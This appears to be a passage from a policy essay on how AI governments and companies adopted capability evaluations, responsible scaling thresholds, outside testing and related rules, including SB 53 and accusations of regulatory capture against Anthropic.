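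Much of the organisation's earlier work continued. As the AI Safety Institute, it had tested whether AI could help people carry out harmful tasks and what AI agents could do with little supervision, and these subjects fit equally well under "security". In July 2025, under its new name, it launched the Alignment Project, which increased funding for alignment research.

The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center kept its voluntary agreements with companies and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. Its new duties included assessing foreign AI systems and opposing foreign regulation it considered burdensome to American companies. That autumn it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese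 company DeepSeek.

Capability evaluation survived these changes in both countries, even though their governments wanted to distance themselves from the word "safety". This suggests that it did not depend heavily on the word's prestige. The renaming is not a clean test of a label's effect, though, because political priorities changed at the same time. Researchers whose work on bias no longer fitted those priorities may have been hurt by that change as well as by the new name.

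### Why thresholds suited governments

METR designed its proposal to appeal to people who disagree about AI. People who think dangerous capabilities are decades away can accept a promise to respond if they appear because they expect it to require little of them, while people who expect those capabilities soon can accept it because it should lead to a pause. Painter credits the approach with shifting arguments from general intuitions about progress to particular threats.

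Responsible scaling also gave officials something specific to write down. *RSPs are pauses done right*, written by an Anthropic researcher, argued that campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy, while responsible scaling was "a very concrete policy proposal". The comparison favours the researcher's employer, but a government does need to define what a company must do and when. Other industries provided precedents. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* describes a workshop where people from nuclear power and aviation joined AI companies to discuss how thresholds work.

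Companies had reason to accept the approach because they could set the thresholds themselves. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), published two months before Anthropic's policy, argued that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough and that governments would have to intervene. Most of the early official texts still relied on voluntary promises. SB 53 is binding, but it also lets companies choose the thresholds. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, saying that it would formalise what leading developers already did.

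Once a few companies had policies, others could imitate them more easily. Painter says that firms with plenty of security experts mainly needed to know what their competitors had promised. This could be herding, but a company may also want to match its rivals to avoid looking careless or bearing higher costs. Painter adds that making a policy led some companies to hire more security and safety staff, because managers could see that weak safeguards might one day delay a product.

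Researchers can also measure bias, but both governments gave it less attention in 2025, so being measurable was not enough by itself. Capability evaluation had the further advantage of covering weapons and cyberattacks, which defence and intelligence officials already considered their responsibility. Three of the seven original members of the taskforce's advisory board came from British national security, including the director of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency.

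These advantages explain the broad pattern better than fame does. Thresholds, testing and published plans spread furthest, while binding pauses and government limits made much less progress, although many of the same prominent people supported them. Reputation is more useful for explaining how ideas first reached decision-makers. In 2023 a few well-connected people could take a draft idea to a company and a government within months, while an unknown group with the same idea would probably have struggled to get those meetings.

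Capability tests may not remain adequate, even though governments have taken them up. Barnes told Filan (2024), in *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, that these tests mattered most at the time because most of the case for current models being safe depended on them. The argument was that the models were unable to do serious harm. In 2025 Painter warned that this argument was becoming harder to make for almost every threat, since models kept passing tests designed to be difficult. Developers will increasingly have to show that a capable model is well controlled or aligned, and there are fewer established methods for showing this that officials can require.

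### Outside testing and regulatory capture

Official texts have been less definite about who should run the tests. The British guide recommended letting independent evaluators examine models, especially before release. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. In November 2026 OpenAI named four outside groups that would evaluate its models and safeguards, including Goodfire, which it had considered buying.

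Company support for safety rules has also attracted suspicion. In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic of pursuing a strategy of regulatory capture, in which an industry gets rules that serve its own interests. A large company might support expensive requirements because smaller competitors can't afford them. Painter had described a realistic version of this problem, in which a startup with 30 employees said that meeting strict security standards might force it to stop research and put the whole team on security.

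Anthropic has also wanted others to adopt its approach. The 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* said that risk governance should be "exportable". A company would want this if it hoped to burden its rivals, but also if it believed the risks were real and feared losing ground by acting alone.

The details of a law would be better evidence of regulatory capture than the reputation of its supporters. SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which limits the harm to startups. A federal law would be less open to the charge of capture if it had a similar exemption, or if a government agency, rather than the companies, chose the outside testers. If developers choose and pay their own testers, the best-known evaluation groups will have an advantage in winning clients and a strong reason not to upset them.
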